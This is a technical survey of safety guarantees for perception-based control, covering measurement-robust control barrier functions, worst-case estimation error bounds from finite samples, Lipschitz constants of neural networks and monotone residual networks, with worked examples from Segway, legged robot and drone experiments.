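Kolathaya and Ames studied disturbances that add to the input. Their example shows that safety without disturbances does not imply input-to-state safety. The plant is dx/dt = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. The input u = 0 keeps the state in the set, but a constant disturbance of 1 on the input drives the state from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 time units. With h = 2 − x, the feedback u = −x² gives dh/dt ≥ x − d²/4 for disturbances of size d, so the state stays below 2 + d²/4. This guarantee is also conservative. At x = 2 the feedback gives dh/dt ≥ 18 − 4d, so the original set is forward invariant for every d up to 4.5.

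Neither ISS nor input-to-state safety implies the other. The car's loop is ISS, but the set |p| ≤ 1 is not input-to-state safe, because the car can leave it even with no error. The corridor robot's loop, dp/dt = p − p³, is not ISS, but the space between its walls at ±2 is input-to-state safe, and the robot can pass a wall only if the added velocity error exceeds 6.

Input-to-state stability (ISS) with respect to a set S connects ISS to input-to-state safety. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) gives the two definitions side by side. In the set version, the distance to S replaces the distance to an equilibrium in the ISS inequality. If the state starts inside S, the β term is zero and the inequality bounds the largest violation, as in input-to-state safety. If it starts outside S, the β term adds a guarantee that it returns to a neighbourhood of S. *Input-to-State Safety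 and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a more recent definition that also includes the effect of the initial state, and uses it to analyse groups of machines whose safety depends on one another.

If the boundary of S is a wall, even a bounded violation means a collision. To prevent this, the designer can set the boundary of S back from the wall by γ(E), or change the filter so that S itself stays invariant.

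### The measurement-robust condition

Dean and colleagues took the second route in 2020 with measurement-robust control barrier functions. Write the barrier inequality as c(x, u) ≥ 0, with

c(x, u) = F(x) + G(x)u + α(h(x)).

The filter can evaluate c only at the estimate x̂, but the inequality has to hold at the true state, which lies within E of x̂. Lipschitz constants bound how much c can drop over that distance. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. Let L_F, L_G and L_α be the Lipschitz constants of F, G and α(h(x)).

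Moving from x̂ to x changes F by at most L_F·E and α(h) by at most L_α·E. It changes G by at most L_G·E, which changes the product Gu by at most L_G·E·‖u‖. The inequality therefore holds at the true state if

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − E·(L_F + L_α + L_G·‖u‖) ≥ 0.

L_F accounts for uncertainty about how the plant drifts without input, and L_α for uncertainty about how close the boundary is. The L_G term accounts for uncertainty about the direction in which the input pushes the plant. It grows with the input because the same error in direction has a larger effect when the input is larger. When E = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

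For the one-sided example, L_F = L_α = 1 and L_G = 0, so with E = 0.1 the filter applies u = 1 − 2x̂ − 0.2. The state now comes to rest at exactly 1 with the worst error, −0.1, at 0.8 with a perfect estimate, and at 0.6 with an error of +0.1.

The method can also subtract a larger margin than necessary. For the plant dx/dt = −x + u with the same h and α, the terms in x cancel, so the ordinary condition is u ≤ 1 at every state and estimation error cannot affect it. The robust condition still requires u ≤ 1 − 2E because it bounds F and α(h) separately.

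Sometimes no input satisfies the robust condition. An input of size ‖u‖ can raise the left-hand side by at most ‖G(x̂)‖·‖u‖, but it also increases the required margin by L_G·E·‖u‖. If ‖G(x̂)‖ is larger than L_G·E, a large enough input always satisfies the condition, provided the actuators can deliver it. Otherwise the best choice is u = 0, and no input satisfies the condition wherever F(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) is smaller than E·(L_F + L_α).

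This already happens for dx/dt = x + u with the two-sided safe set |x| ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x² and α(s) = as, the constants on the safe set are L_F = 4, L_G = 2 and L_α = 2a. At x̂ = 0 both F and G are zero, so the condition reduces to a ≥ E·(4 + 2a), which no value of a satisfies once E reaches 1/2. But the controller u = −3x̂ keeps the same set invariant for errors up to 2/3. The robust condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and here it fails in the middle of the set, where there is no danger. To keep the filter running in such cases, engineers often let it violate the condition at a high penalty, which gives up the strict guarantee.

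### Tests on Segways

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. They first subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. The Segway left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. They then estimated position and pitch from virtual camera images using kernel ridge regression, a simpler learning method than a neural network, trained on 800 images. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set.

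The theorem does not quite cover the second result, because the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper changes within a grid cell.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test, on a Segway that estimated its position with an onboard camera. The Segway drove at 1 metre per second towards a line 2 metres from its origin. The team used motion-capture data to choose an error bound of 0.4 metres. Without the robust terms, the Segway's true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position stayed behind it. With the robust terms, both positions stayed behind the line.

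A Segway cannot stop instantly, so a filter based only on the distance to the line may intervene too late for any available torque to prevent a crossing. Cosner and colleagues addressed this by adding a backup controller that balances the Segway upright. The filter allows only states from which the backup controller could bring the Segway into a region known to be safe within one second, without crossing the line.

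### Later filters and legged robots

A camera's errors depend on texture and light, so a single error bound for all surroundings is crude. In *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the error at each pixel. Their four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, carried three cameras in a row. An object's apparent shift between the outer cameras should equal the sum of its shifts between neighbouring cameras, and any mismatch reveals an error without ground truth. The robot could therefore keep training the network as it walked.

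The robot was sent towards a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window. With a standard filter, it walked into the obstacle every time. With a robust filter and a pretrained network, it stayed safe but stopped too far away. With continued training, it generally stopped near the intended distance of 0.33 metres after correcting some small violations, although it backed away from the glass. The safety proof would require the predicted error distribution to be exactly right, and nothing ensures this. For instance, if the errors agree across all three camera pairs, there is no mismatch to learn from.

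Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a robust filter that needs no error bound in advance. They tighten the ordinary inequality by γ₁‖G‖ + γ₂‖G‖², with two positive constants that the designer chooses. An estimation error changes the input from k(x) to k(x̂), so it acts like an actuator error. The size of that actuator error is at most σ(E), the largest change in k when its argument moves by at most E, which is the controller's modulus of continuity. If σ(E) ≤ γ₁, the safe set itself is forward invariant. For somewhat larger errors, the enlarged set with

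h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(σ(E) − γ₁)²/(4γ₂))

is invariant instead. A filter of this kind exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, if the input has no limits. Larger constants do not always help, because they make the controller more sensitive to its argument and so increase σ(E). They also cost performance. In a simulated corridor, the robot with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and a small error stayed near the midline and made no attempt to follow its reference path.

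Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, therefore adjust γ₁ and γ₂ during operation. Their tracked robot samples states around its current estimate, computes how much the input varies among them, and picks the constants that enlarge the safe set least. The robot performed better than with earlier formulations. However, the guarantee becomes approximate because the largest variation among a few samples may be smaller than the true maximum.

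Other filters search for one input that is safe for every state compatible with the estimate. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes that set of states while the machine runs by applying verification tools to the network. The drawback of this approach is that a machine facing an obstacle slows down or stops when some of the possible states require steering left and others require steering right.

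In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) proposed a compromise filter that takes the worst case of F + α(h) over all possible states but evaluates G only at the estimate, so it commits to a direction. This leaves a gap in the proof, which an extra calculation can close after the filter has chosen its input. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter and then fine-tuned it in simulation. The table gives their results for a simulated drone that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per filter and position errors of up to 0.3 metres.

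| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, constants adjusted online | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One input for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case of F + α(h) only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned imitation | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

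The comparison does not include Dean and colleagues' 2020 filter. In a hardware test, a Unitree Go2 robot walked between two obstacles while its odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18% and had an added sideways bias of 15 centimetres. The learned filter avoided collisions in all ten runs, while the standard filter avoided them in seven. Ten runs is a small sample, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee.

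### A bound that holds only inside the domain

All of these proofs use an error bound, and a network's bound usually holds only in some domain D, such as the region that its training samples cover. The reasoning then looks circular, because the proofs use the bound to show that the machine stays in D, but the bound holds only while the machine is in D.

A first-exit argument removes the circularity. Suppose that D contains the safe set S plus a thin margin around it, and that for errors up to E the velocity on the boundary of S points strictly inwards. If a trajectory starting in S left it, then by continuity it would be on the boundary at the moment T when it began to leave. It would still be in D at T and for a short time afterwards, so the error would be at most E throughout. The velocity would then point inwards, so the trajectory cannot leave at T. The argument does not depend on the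 error at states that the machine never reaches.

Suppose the network's error in the scalar loop is at most 0.5 wherever |x| ≤ 1.05. Between x = 1 and x = 1.05 the velocity is at most −0.5, so a state that starts with |x| ≤ 1 never leaves that range. Even an error of 100 at x = 2 would not change this, because the state never reaches x = 2.

The argument is even simpler for digital controllers, because it can use induction over the samples. As with the corridor drone, if the error bound holds at one sample, the machine stays in the region where the bound also applies at the next.

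The margin matters when estimates can jump. If D ended exactly at the boundary of S, a state on the boundary could leave S under the large errors that begin just beyond it. Dean and colleagues need the error bound only on S itself, but they assume that the estimate varies continuously with the state, which rules out such a jump. Nanayakkara and colleagues assume an error bound at all times, so they avoid the circularity. Their proof has a similar structure, though, in that they first show that a larger set is invariant and then derive the finer guarantee inside it.

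The circle does not always close. Let E(r) be the network's largest error over the states with |x| ≤ r. In the scalar loop the velocity at x = r points inwards for all such errors if

(3/2)·E(r) < r.

Any r that satisfies this inequality gives an invariant set. Suppose E(r) = 0.1 + 0.5r², so the estimates get worse farther from the equilibrium. The inequality then holds for r between about 0.17 and 1.16. Every state that starts within 1.16 of the equilibrium stays there and ends up within about 0.17 of it. If the constant is 0.3 instead of 0.1, no r satisfies the inequality. The worst permitted error then gives dx/dt = 1.5x² − 2x + 0.9, which is positive for every x, so the state grows without bound even if it starts at the equilibrium.

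A similar problem arises if the safety proof yields only an enlarged set. The error bound then has to hold on the enlarged set, whose size depends on the bound. With an error of 0.8, the scalar loop can reach 1.2, so a bound established only for |x| ≤ 1 is not enough for the proof. If the same bound holds for |x| ≤ 1.3, it shows that the state stays within 1.25.

The argument also covers only exits from D that the loop itself could cause. A gust can carry a drone out of D unless the boundary check includes a bound on the wind. If the error bound assumes daylight, it is no longer guaranteed after dark, even if the drone's position stays inside S.

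## Worst-case estimator error from finitely many samples

Every guarantee for the controller so far assumes a worst-case error bound E. If the state x produces the measurement h(x) and the network p turns it into an estimate, the smallest valid bound on the operating domain D is

E = sup |p(h(x)) − x| over all x in D.

An estimation error at a single state between the tested ones can destabilize the loop. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives the example of an unstable one-dimensional plant whose estimator is exact throughout an interval except at one point, where it returns zero. The estimator's average error over the interval is zero, but a suitable reference signal steers the plant onto that point, and the wrong estimate lets the state reach the edge of the interval. From there on, the estimator returns zero and the state grows without limit.

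### A good network exists, but training may not find it

Universal approximation theorems concern the largest error instead of the average, but they guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training on samples will produce them. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) defines the property to mean that, for every target function f of a given kind and every ε > 0, some network in the class stays within ε of f at every point of the domain.

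Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as much. They also studied targets that are themselves networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, so some network matches each target exactly. They proved that any algorithm that guarantees a given worst-case accuracy for all such targets still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This result also holds for algorithms that choose each sample after seeing the previous ones.

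That theorem applies when all we know about the target is its architecture and the size of its weights. An engineer usually also knows that the machine's state has few dimensions and that nearby states mostly produce similar measurements.

### Recovering the state from the measurement

If two states produce the same measurement, every estimator returns the same answer for both, so its error at one of them is at least half the distance between them, however much data it was trained on. For two identical corridors 20 metres apart, the worst-case error is at least 10 metres. An engineer can restrict D to one corridor, but must then prove that the machine starts there and never enters the other.

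A robot with LiDAR beside a long smooth wall, with nothing else in range, can measure its heading and its distance from the wall, but not its position along the wall, because every such position gives the same scan. Over a 30-metre stretch, the worst-case error in that position is at least 15 metres. If the controller only has to keep a fixed distance from the wall, the estimator can leave out position along it.

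Most real walls have some features, and then the state may be recoverable in theory but not in practice. Suppose that a range sensor points straight at a wall, and its reading falls by 1 millimetre for every metre that the robot drives. The reading determines the robot's position, but a range error of 5 millimetres shifts the estimate by 5 metres. A useful condition has to limit this magnification. There must be a constant L_inv such that

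|x₁ − x₂| ≤ L_inv · |h(x₁) − h(x₂)|

for all states in D. This is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse map, from measurements back to states. It is 1,000 for the range sensor, and no finite value works for the corridors. Dean and Recht assume that a finite constant exists. They consider it reasonable for a dashboard camera in surroundings with enough features that every camera pose gives a unique image.

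When the lighting varies, two different states must never produce the same image, even if each is lit differently. Suppose a robot judges its distance r from a lamp by the brightness I/r², and the lamp's power I can be anywhere from 1 to 4. A reading of 1 fits every distance from 1 to 2, so the worst-case error is at least 0.5. A robot that uses the lamp's apparent size instead avoids this problem, but its training samples must still cover the range of lighting as well as positions, unless the engineer can show that lighting barely affects the estimate. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean and colleagues treat the scene as fixed, but remark that many of their results extend to disturbances that change the estimate by a bounded amount. They name random pixel noise, brightness corrections and small occlusions as disturbances that many vision algorithms tolerate.

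### The bound for a Lipschitz network

Let g be the inverse map, with Lipschitz constant L_inv, and let L_p be the Lipschitz constant of the network. Suppose that the network's error is at most ε₀ at every training sample, and that every measurement in the domain lies within a distance ρ of some sample. For any measurement y with nearest sample yᵢ,

|p(y) − g(y)| ≤ |p(y) − p(yᵢ)| + |p(yᵢ) − g(yᵢ)| + |g(yᵢ) − g(y)|.

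The first term is at most L_p·ρ, the second at most ε₀ and the third at most L_inv·ρ. The worst-case error is therefore at most

ε₀ + (L_p + L_inv)·ρ,

which is the training error plus the sum of the two Lipschitz constants times the sample spacing. The training error here is the largest error at any sample, not the average that training minimises. These assumptions do not allow a smaller bound. Between two samples 2ρ apart, the network's output can climb at slope L_p up to the midpoint while the true value falls at slope L_inv, and both can then return.

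An engineer cannot feasibly cover the space of all images this densely. A colour image of 300 by 400 pixels, the size Dean and Recht used, consists of 360,000 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each number would contain more than 10^108,000 images. But almost none of these images can occur in the loop. In a fixed scene, the camera can only produce the images h(x) for states x in D. If the state has three dimensions, these images form a three-dimensional surface, which the engineer can cover by covering D.

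Let L_h be the Lipschitz constant of h. Moving a distance ρ in D changes the image by at most L_h·ρ and the network's output by at most L_p·L_h·ρ, while the true state changes by ρ. The bound becomes

ε₀ + (L_p·L_h + 1)·ρ,

where ρ is now the spacing of the sampled states. With ε₀ = 0.02 metres, ρ = 0.01 metres and L_p·L_h = 2, the error is at most 0.05 metres. With L_p·L_h = 50 the bound is 0.53 metres, too much for the corridor drone, which tolerates 0.4.

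### How many samples this takes

Here the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. If a grid divides the d-dimensional unit cube into small cubes of side 2ρ, then (1/(2ρ))^d samples, one at the centre of each small cube, are enough to put every state within ρ of a sample. For ρ = 0.01 this is 50^d samples.

| State dimensions | Samples | Time at ten samples per second |
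|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | about 4 minutes |
| 3 | 125,000 | about 3.5 hours |
| 6 | about 16 billion | about 50 years |

Sampling on a fine grid is feasible for a ground robot with two coordinates and a heading, but not for a drone that needs its position and all three angles. A coarser grid with ρ = 0.1 takes only 15,625 samples in six dimensions, but it makes the spacing term in the bound ten times as large.

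L_h is the harder problem because it depends on the surroundings and may be infinite. When a LiDAR beam passes the edge of a doorway, the reading can jump from 2 metres to 8, however little the robot has moved.

### Keeping the loop near its training data

Dean and colleagues do without separate constants for the scene and the network, because they bound the slope of the error directly. Their plant is linear with known matrices,

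xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Hwₖ,

where wₖ is a disturbance. The network estimates only a part Cx of the state, such as the position, so its error is e(x) = p(h(x)) − Cx. The smoothness assumption is that, within a radius r of each training state x_d,

|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S·|x − x_d|.

If the training error is at most R₀, the error at x is at most R₀ + S·|x − x_d|. The slope S can be much smaller than L_p·L_h + 1. For example, if a network overestimates every offset by 10%, its output changes 1.1 times as fast as the state, so the general bound uses a factor of 2.1, while the error has a slope of only 0.1.

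To estimate S, they take a second set of samples around each training state and compute the largest slope Ŝ of the error between any of these and the training state. The true maximum may lie between samples, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + η/τ) + L·η/τ.

Here η is the spacing of the second set, L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, and the steepest slope occurs farther than τ from the training state. With Ŝ = 0.3, η = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 1, the corrected slope is 0.43. The engineer has to assume L and τ, so the samples alone do not prove the bound.

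The controller then has to keep the machine where the slope bound holds. Let Γ be the loop's gain, and let δ be the greatest distance from the training data that the machine would reach with exact estimates. The actual distance d satisfies

d ≤ δ + Γ·(R₀ + S·d), and therefore d ≤ (δ + Γ·R₀)/(1 − Γ·S) if Γ·S < 1.

This is at most r, so that the machine stays within the radius, if

Γ ≤ (1 − δ/r)/(S + R₀/r).

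Induction over the steps, as for the corridor drone, completes the proof and also shows that the estimation error never exceeds (R₀ + S·δ)/(1 − Γ·S). The paper prints δ in place of S·δ, which makes the bound too small when S is greater than 1.

If S = 0.5, R₀ = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the gain Γ can be at most 1.33. With Γ = 1.2, the machine stays within 0.4 of the training data and the estimator's error stays within 0.25. With Γ = 1.4, the distance bound rises to 0.57, which exceeds the radius r, so the guarantee no longer holds.

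Dean and colleagues build this condition into the design of the controller using system level synthesis. This method takes the loop's responses to disturbances and errors as the unknowns and recovers the controller from them afterwards. The plant's equations are linear in these responses and the condition on Γ is convex, so a computer can solve the problem efficiently, apart from a one-dimensional search over the error bound. For a machine that follows waypoints, the condition becomes

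(S + R₀/r)·Γ + (Δ/r)·Γ_w + r_ref/r ≤ 1,

where Δ is the largest step between waypoints, Γ_w is the gain from those steps to the tracking error, and r_ref is the distance of the waypoints from the training data. No controller can make both gains arbitrarily small. A worse network therefore leaves less room for long steps or for waypoints far from the training route, and sometimes no controller qualifies.

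For one class of linear loops, Dean and colleagues construct an error function with slope S for which the equilibrium is asymptotically stable only if Γ is below 1/S. The condition therefore cannot be relaxed for those loops without more information about the error, even though conditions of this type have a reputation for rejecting loops that would work.

They tested the method in two simulations. In both, the plant slid in two dimensions like a hovercraft and had to follow a periodic route. The first simulation used a linear estimator on synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background. The second used 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA and tested two estimators. One was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. The other was visual odometry, which matches features in the new image with those in a database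 of about 200 images taken from known poses.

For all three estimators, the error grew with distance from the nearest training state roughly as the slope bound requires. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the machine within a bounded distance of the training data. Two standard optimal controllers, designed without the condition, drove it away from the data until perception failed. The result is encouraging, but the plant was much simpler than a car. Visual odometry can also violate the smoothness assumption when feature matching fails, although this did not happen under the robust controllers. Dean and colleagues caution that the constants in such bounds are hard to measure, because even the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, does not estimate a maximum reliably.

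### A uniform bound for kernel regression

Dean and Recht used Nadaraya–Watson regression, a form of kernel regression that is easier to analyse between samples than a neural network. It averages the recorded positions of all training images within a distance b, the bandwidth, of the current image, and gives closer images more weight. The camera took each of these images within L_inv·b of its current position, so averaging adds an error of at most L_inv·b. The recorded positions also contain random errors of at most σ, because they come from a simple, noisy sensor, but averaging over many images reduces the effect of these errors.

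During training, a controller steers the machine to positions drawn uniformly from a region somewhat larger than the one in which it will operate. Let T be the number of samples, m the dimension of the position and r the radius of the operating region. If T is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − q the error at every position in that region is at most

L_inv·b + σ·T^(−1/4)·(√2·L_h·r/b)^(m/4)·(√(m·log(T²/q)) + 1).

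The probability is over the random draw of the training data. If the bound holds for a given draw, it holds at all positions simultaneously, so it can serve as E. A smaller bandwidth b reduces the first term but raises the second. With the best choice of b, the error falls as T^(−1/(m+4)), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as much data in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in six. Without noise, halving the spacing of a grid takes only 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

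In the CARLA simulator, a drone with a downward camera used an estimator trained on 2,000 images from circles 35 to 45 metres in radius. The drone followed an ellipse with semi-axes of 40 and 38 metres well. When the second semi-axis was shortened to 32 metres, the route left the sampled region, the estimator's errors grew and the drone became unstable. It briefly regained a good estimate but did not recover. A simulated car failed even on a route whose positions the training data covered well. Its images also depended on its heading, which the data did not cover densely. The dimension used to calculate how many samples are needed therefore has to include every variable that affects the image, even those the controller does not need.

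### Lipschitz constants of real networks

Applying the general bound to a neural network requires a value for L_p. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that L_p is always finite for ordinary feedforward networks. Each layer's matrix magnifies differences by at most its largest singular value, and common activation functions do not magnify them, so the product of these singular values is an upper bound on L_p. This bound is often far too large. For example, if the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, each layer's largest singular value is 10 and the product is 100. With ReLU between the layers, the true constant is 1.

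Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Syed and Hu note in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), so engineers use upper bounds. The tightest practical bounds come from LipSDP, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews. LipSDP describes each activation function by limits on its slope and solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, but this program becomes too large for deep, wide networks. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE is more scalable and nearly as tight, while ECLipsE-Fast is faster still but looser. Syed and Hu improved ECLipsE-Fast, lowering its bounds from 18.8–19.9 to 17.3–19.0 for networks that recognise handwritten digits and have three layers of 100 to 400 neurons.

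Constants of this size require many samples. Suppose that L_p = 18 and L_h = 5, so that moving the camera by a metre changes the image by up to 5 units. Then L_p·L_h + 1 is 91, and keeping the spacing term below 0.1 metres requires a spacing of 1.1 millimetres. Covering a three-dimensional unit cube at this spacing takes about 94 million samples, or 109 days at ten per second. L_p is not needed for monotone networks, because their outputs at neighbouring samples bound the outputs in between.

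Engineers can also impose a small Lipschitz constant during training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying its output by L gives a constant of at most L. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to constrain the layers: a penalty in the training objective, which only pushes the weight matrices towards the constraint, and a suitable parametrisation or a specialised optimiser, either of which can enforce it exactly. But too small a constant increases the training error. If two images differ by 0.1 and their positions by 1 metre, the two estimates from a network with a constant of 5 can differ by at most 0.5 metres, so one of them is off by at least 0.25 metres.

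Residual networks need special layers for this. An ordinary residual layer z + F(z) has a constant of up to 1.1 if F has a constant of 0.1, and 50 such layers give a bound of 117. Murari and colleagues instead analyse layers of the form

z − τWᵀσ(Wz + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. These layers never increase the distance between two inputs. With a single ReLU neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, for example, the layer leaves negative inputs unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 1 − τ, which lies between −1 and 1. Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate every scalar function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also report an extension to vector-valued functions, although Brau and colleagues describe the general vector case as unknown. An engineer can sidestep the question by training one scalar network for each component of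 the state. Juston (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, uses matrix inequalities to construct residual networks with any prescribed constant.

Until recently, constrained networks were small and inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its largest network classified 57.0% of test images correctly. For 41.2% of the images, the network's answer was correct and provably would not change under any perturbation of size up to 36/255. These classification results do not show how accurately such a network would estimate a robot's position. The approach also excludes standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, because these layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Attention has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs, but it may be very large. Brau and colleagues know of no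 transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The software that computes the constant can also be wrong. Power iteration, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes both the constant and the error bound too small. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the value from above. Rounding errors can also make the computed constant wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray, while formally verifying a certifier, found flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of test images as robust, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

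## Monotone residual networks as estimators with an error bound

The general bound on a network's error depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, but monotone networks also have a bound that does not. For two vectors, a ≤ b means that no component of a exceeds the corresponding component of b. Some pairs, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), are not comparable. A map p is monotone if a ≤ b implies p(a) ≤ p(b), so raising an input never lowers any output. For a smooth map, this means that all partial derivatives are non-negative.

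### The sandwich bound

Let g be the true map from measurements to states, and let ω be its modulus of continuity, so that ω(δ) is the largest change in any component of g when no component of the measurement moves by more than δ. Suppose that the network's error at every sample is at most ζ in every component. Suppose also that every measurement y in the domain lies between two samples, y⁻ ≤ y ≤ y⁺, that differ by at most δ in every component. If the network p is monotone, its output at y lies between its outputs at the two samples. For each component i,

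pᵢ(y) ≤ pᵢ(y⁺) ≤ gᵢ(y⁺) + ζ ≤ gᵢ(y) + ω(δ) + ζ.

The same steps with y⁻ give the lower limit, gᵢ(y) − ω(δ) − ζ. The error in any component is therefore at most ω(δ) + ζ.

*Universal Approximation Power of Deep Residual Neural Networks via Nonlinear Control Theory* (Tabuada and Gharesifard, 2020) states the weaker bound 2ω(δ) + 3ζ. Its proof bounds the difference between the true state at y and the network's output at y⁻, then adds the whole difference between the network's outputs at y⁻ and y⁺. The constants do not matter for the paper's purpose, which is to show that the error can be made arbitrarily small. Smaller constants help a lot when an engineer has to meet a fixed error limit.

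Suppose the position changes by at most 2 metres per unit of any reading, so ω(δ) = 2δ. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.02 metres, the direct bound is 0.12 metres and the weaker bound is 0.26 metres. In the scalar loop with a gain of 3/2, the lasting deviation is then at most 0.18 metres instead of 0.39 metres.

The number of samples also differs greatly. Suppose the sensor returns three readings between 0 and 1 and the estimator may be off by 0.4 metres, the error the corridor drone tolerates. The last row of the table applies the Lipschitz bound to an ordinary network with a constant of 18.

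| Bound | Largest grid spacing | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, ω(δ) + ζ | 0.19 | 343 |
| Monotone, 2ω(δ) + 3ζ | 0.085 | 2,197 |
| Lipschitz constant of 18 | 0.038 | 19,683 |

The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of readings, as it does for any grid.

The direct bound is also the best possible under these assumptions, because a monotone network can rise almost to its value at y⁺ immediately above y⁻, and its error there can be arbitrarily close to ω(δ) + ζ.

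The argument does not require the true map g to be monotone, but if g is far from monotone, ζ cannot be small. Suppose every reading is higher at one sample than at another, while the true position is 1 metre lower. If the network is monotone, its estimate cannot be lower at the first sample, so it is wrong by at least half a metre at one of the two.

### Depth as time

The sandwich bound is useful only if monotone networks can fit the samples closely. Tabuada and Gharesifard approached this through the control view of residual networks, in which depth is time and the weights s, W and b are the inputs. In continuous time, the layers become the differential equation

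dz/dt = s(t) Σ(W(t)z + b(t)),

where z starts as the measurement and ends as the estimate, and Σ applies the activation function σ to each component. Each layer of the network simulates one time step of this equation. With shorter steps, the network becomes deeper and its output approaches the exact solution, so whatever the equation can do, a deep enough network can do almost exactly.

Steering the samples is difficult because they all share the same inputs. With three components per sample and 10,000 samples, 13 input signals must control 30,000 coordinates, and samples can move differently only if their positions differ.

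Combining simple inputs can move the samples in ways that no single input can, just as a driver can shift a car sideways by moving forward and backward with the wheels turned. In the network, one input shifts all samples by the same amount. Another moves one component of each sample at speed σ(a), where a is the value of some component of that sample. Suppose we shift all samples by a small h, push with speed σ(a + h), undo the shift, and push backwards with speed σ(a). The net displacement is proportional to σ(a + h) − σ(a), or roughly h·σ′(a). Applying the same construction to the resulting motions gives displacements proportional to σ″, σ‴ and so on.

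To steer d samples independently, the network needs d such patterns of displacement, none of which is a combination of the others. Take three samples at which the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its derivative is σ − σ², so the three patterns are

(1, 1, 1), (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.16, 0.25, 0.16).

Their determinant is −0.054, which is not zero, so the patterns can be combined to produce any three displacements. With the linear activation σ(a) = a, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the third pattern repeats the first and the network cannot move the samples independently.

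Tabuada and Gharesifard found a condition that makes this work for any number of samples: the activation function, or one of its derivatives, must satisfy a quadratic differential equation

ξ′ = a₀ + a₁ξ + a₂ξ², with a₂ ≠ 0.

The determinant is then a non-zero constant times the product of all differences ξ(aᵢ) − ξ(aⱼ). It is non-zero if the values aᵢ are all different and ξ never takes the same value twice, which the theorem also assumes. The activation function must be Lipschitz continuous and non-decreasing.

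The logistic function satisfies the condition with ξ = σ, and so does the hyperbolic tangent, whose derivative is 1 − σ². For softplus, log(1 + exp(ra))/r, the first derivative satisfies it. ReLU has a kink at zero and does not satisfy the condition, but softplus approaches it as r grows, so the conclusions hold approximately for ReLU.

Under this condition, a network with at least two components can bring any finite set of distinct samples as close as desired to any targets. It can reach the targets exactly if at least one component has a different value for every target. The result fails in one dimension, because two points that follow the same differential equation can never pass each other. It is enough for s to switch between 1 and −1, and for each entry of W and b to switch between zero and one other fixed value.

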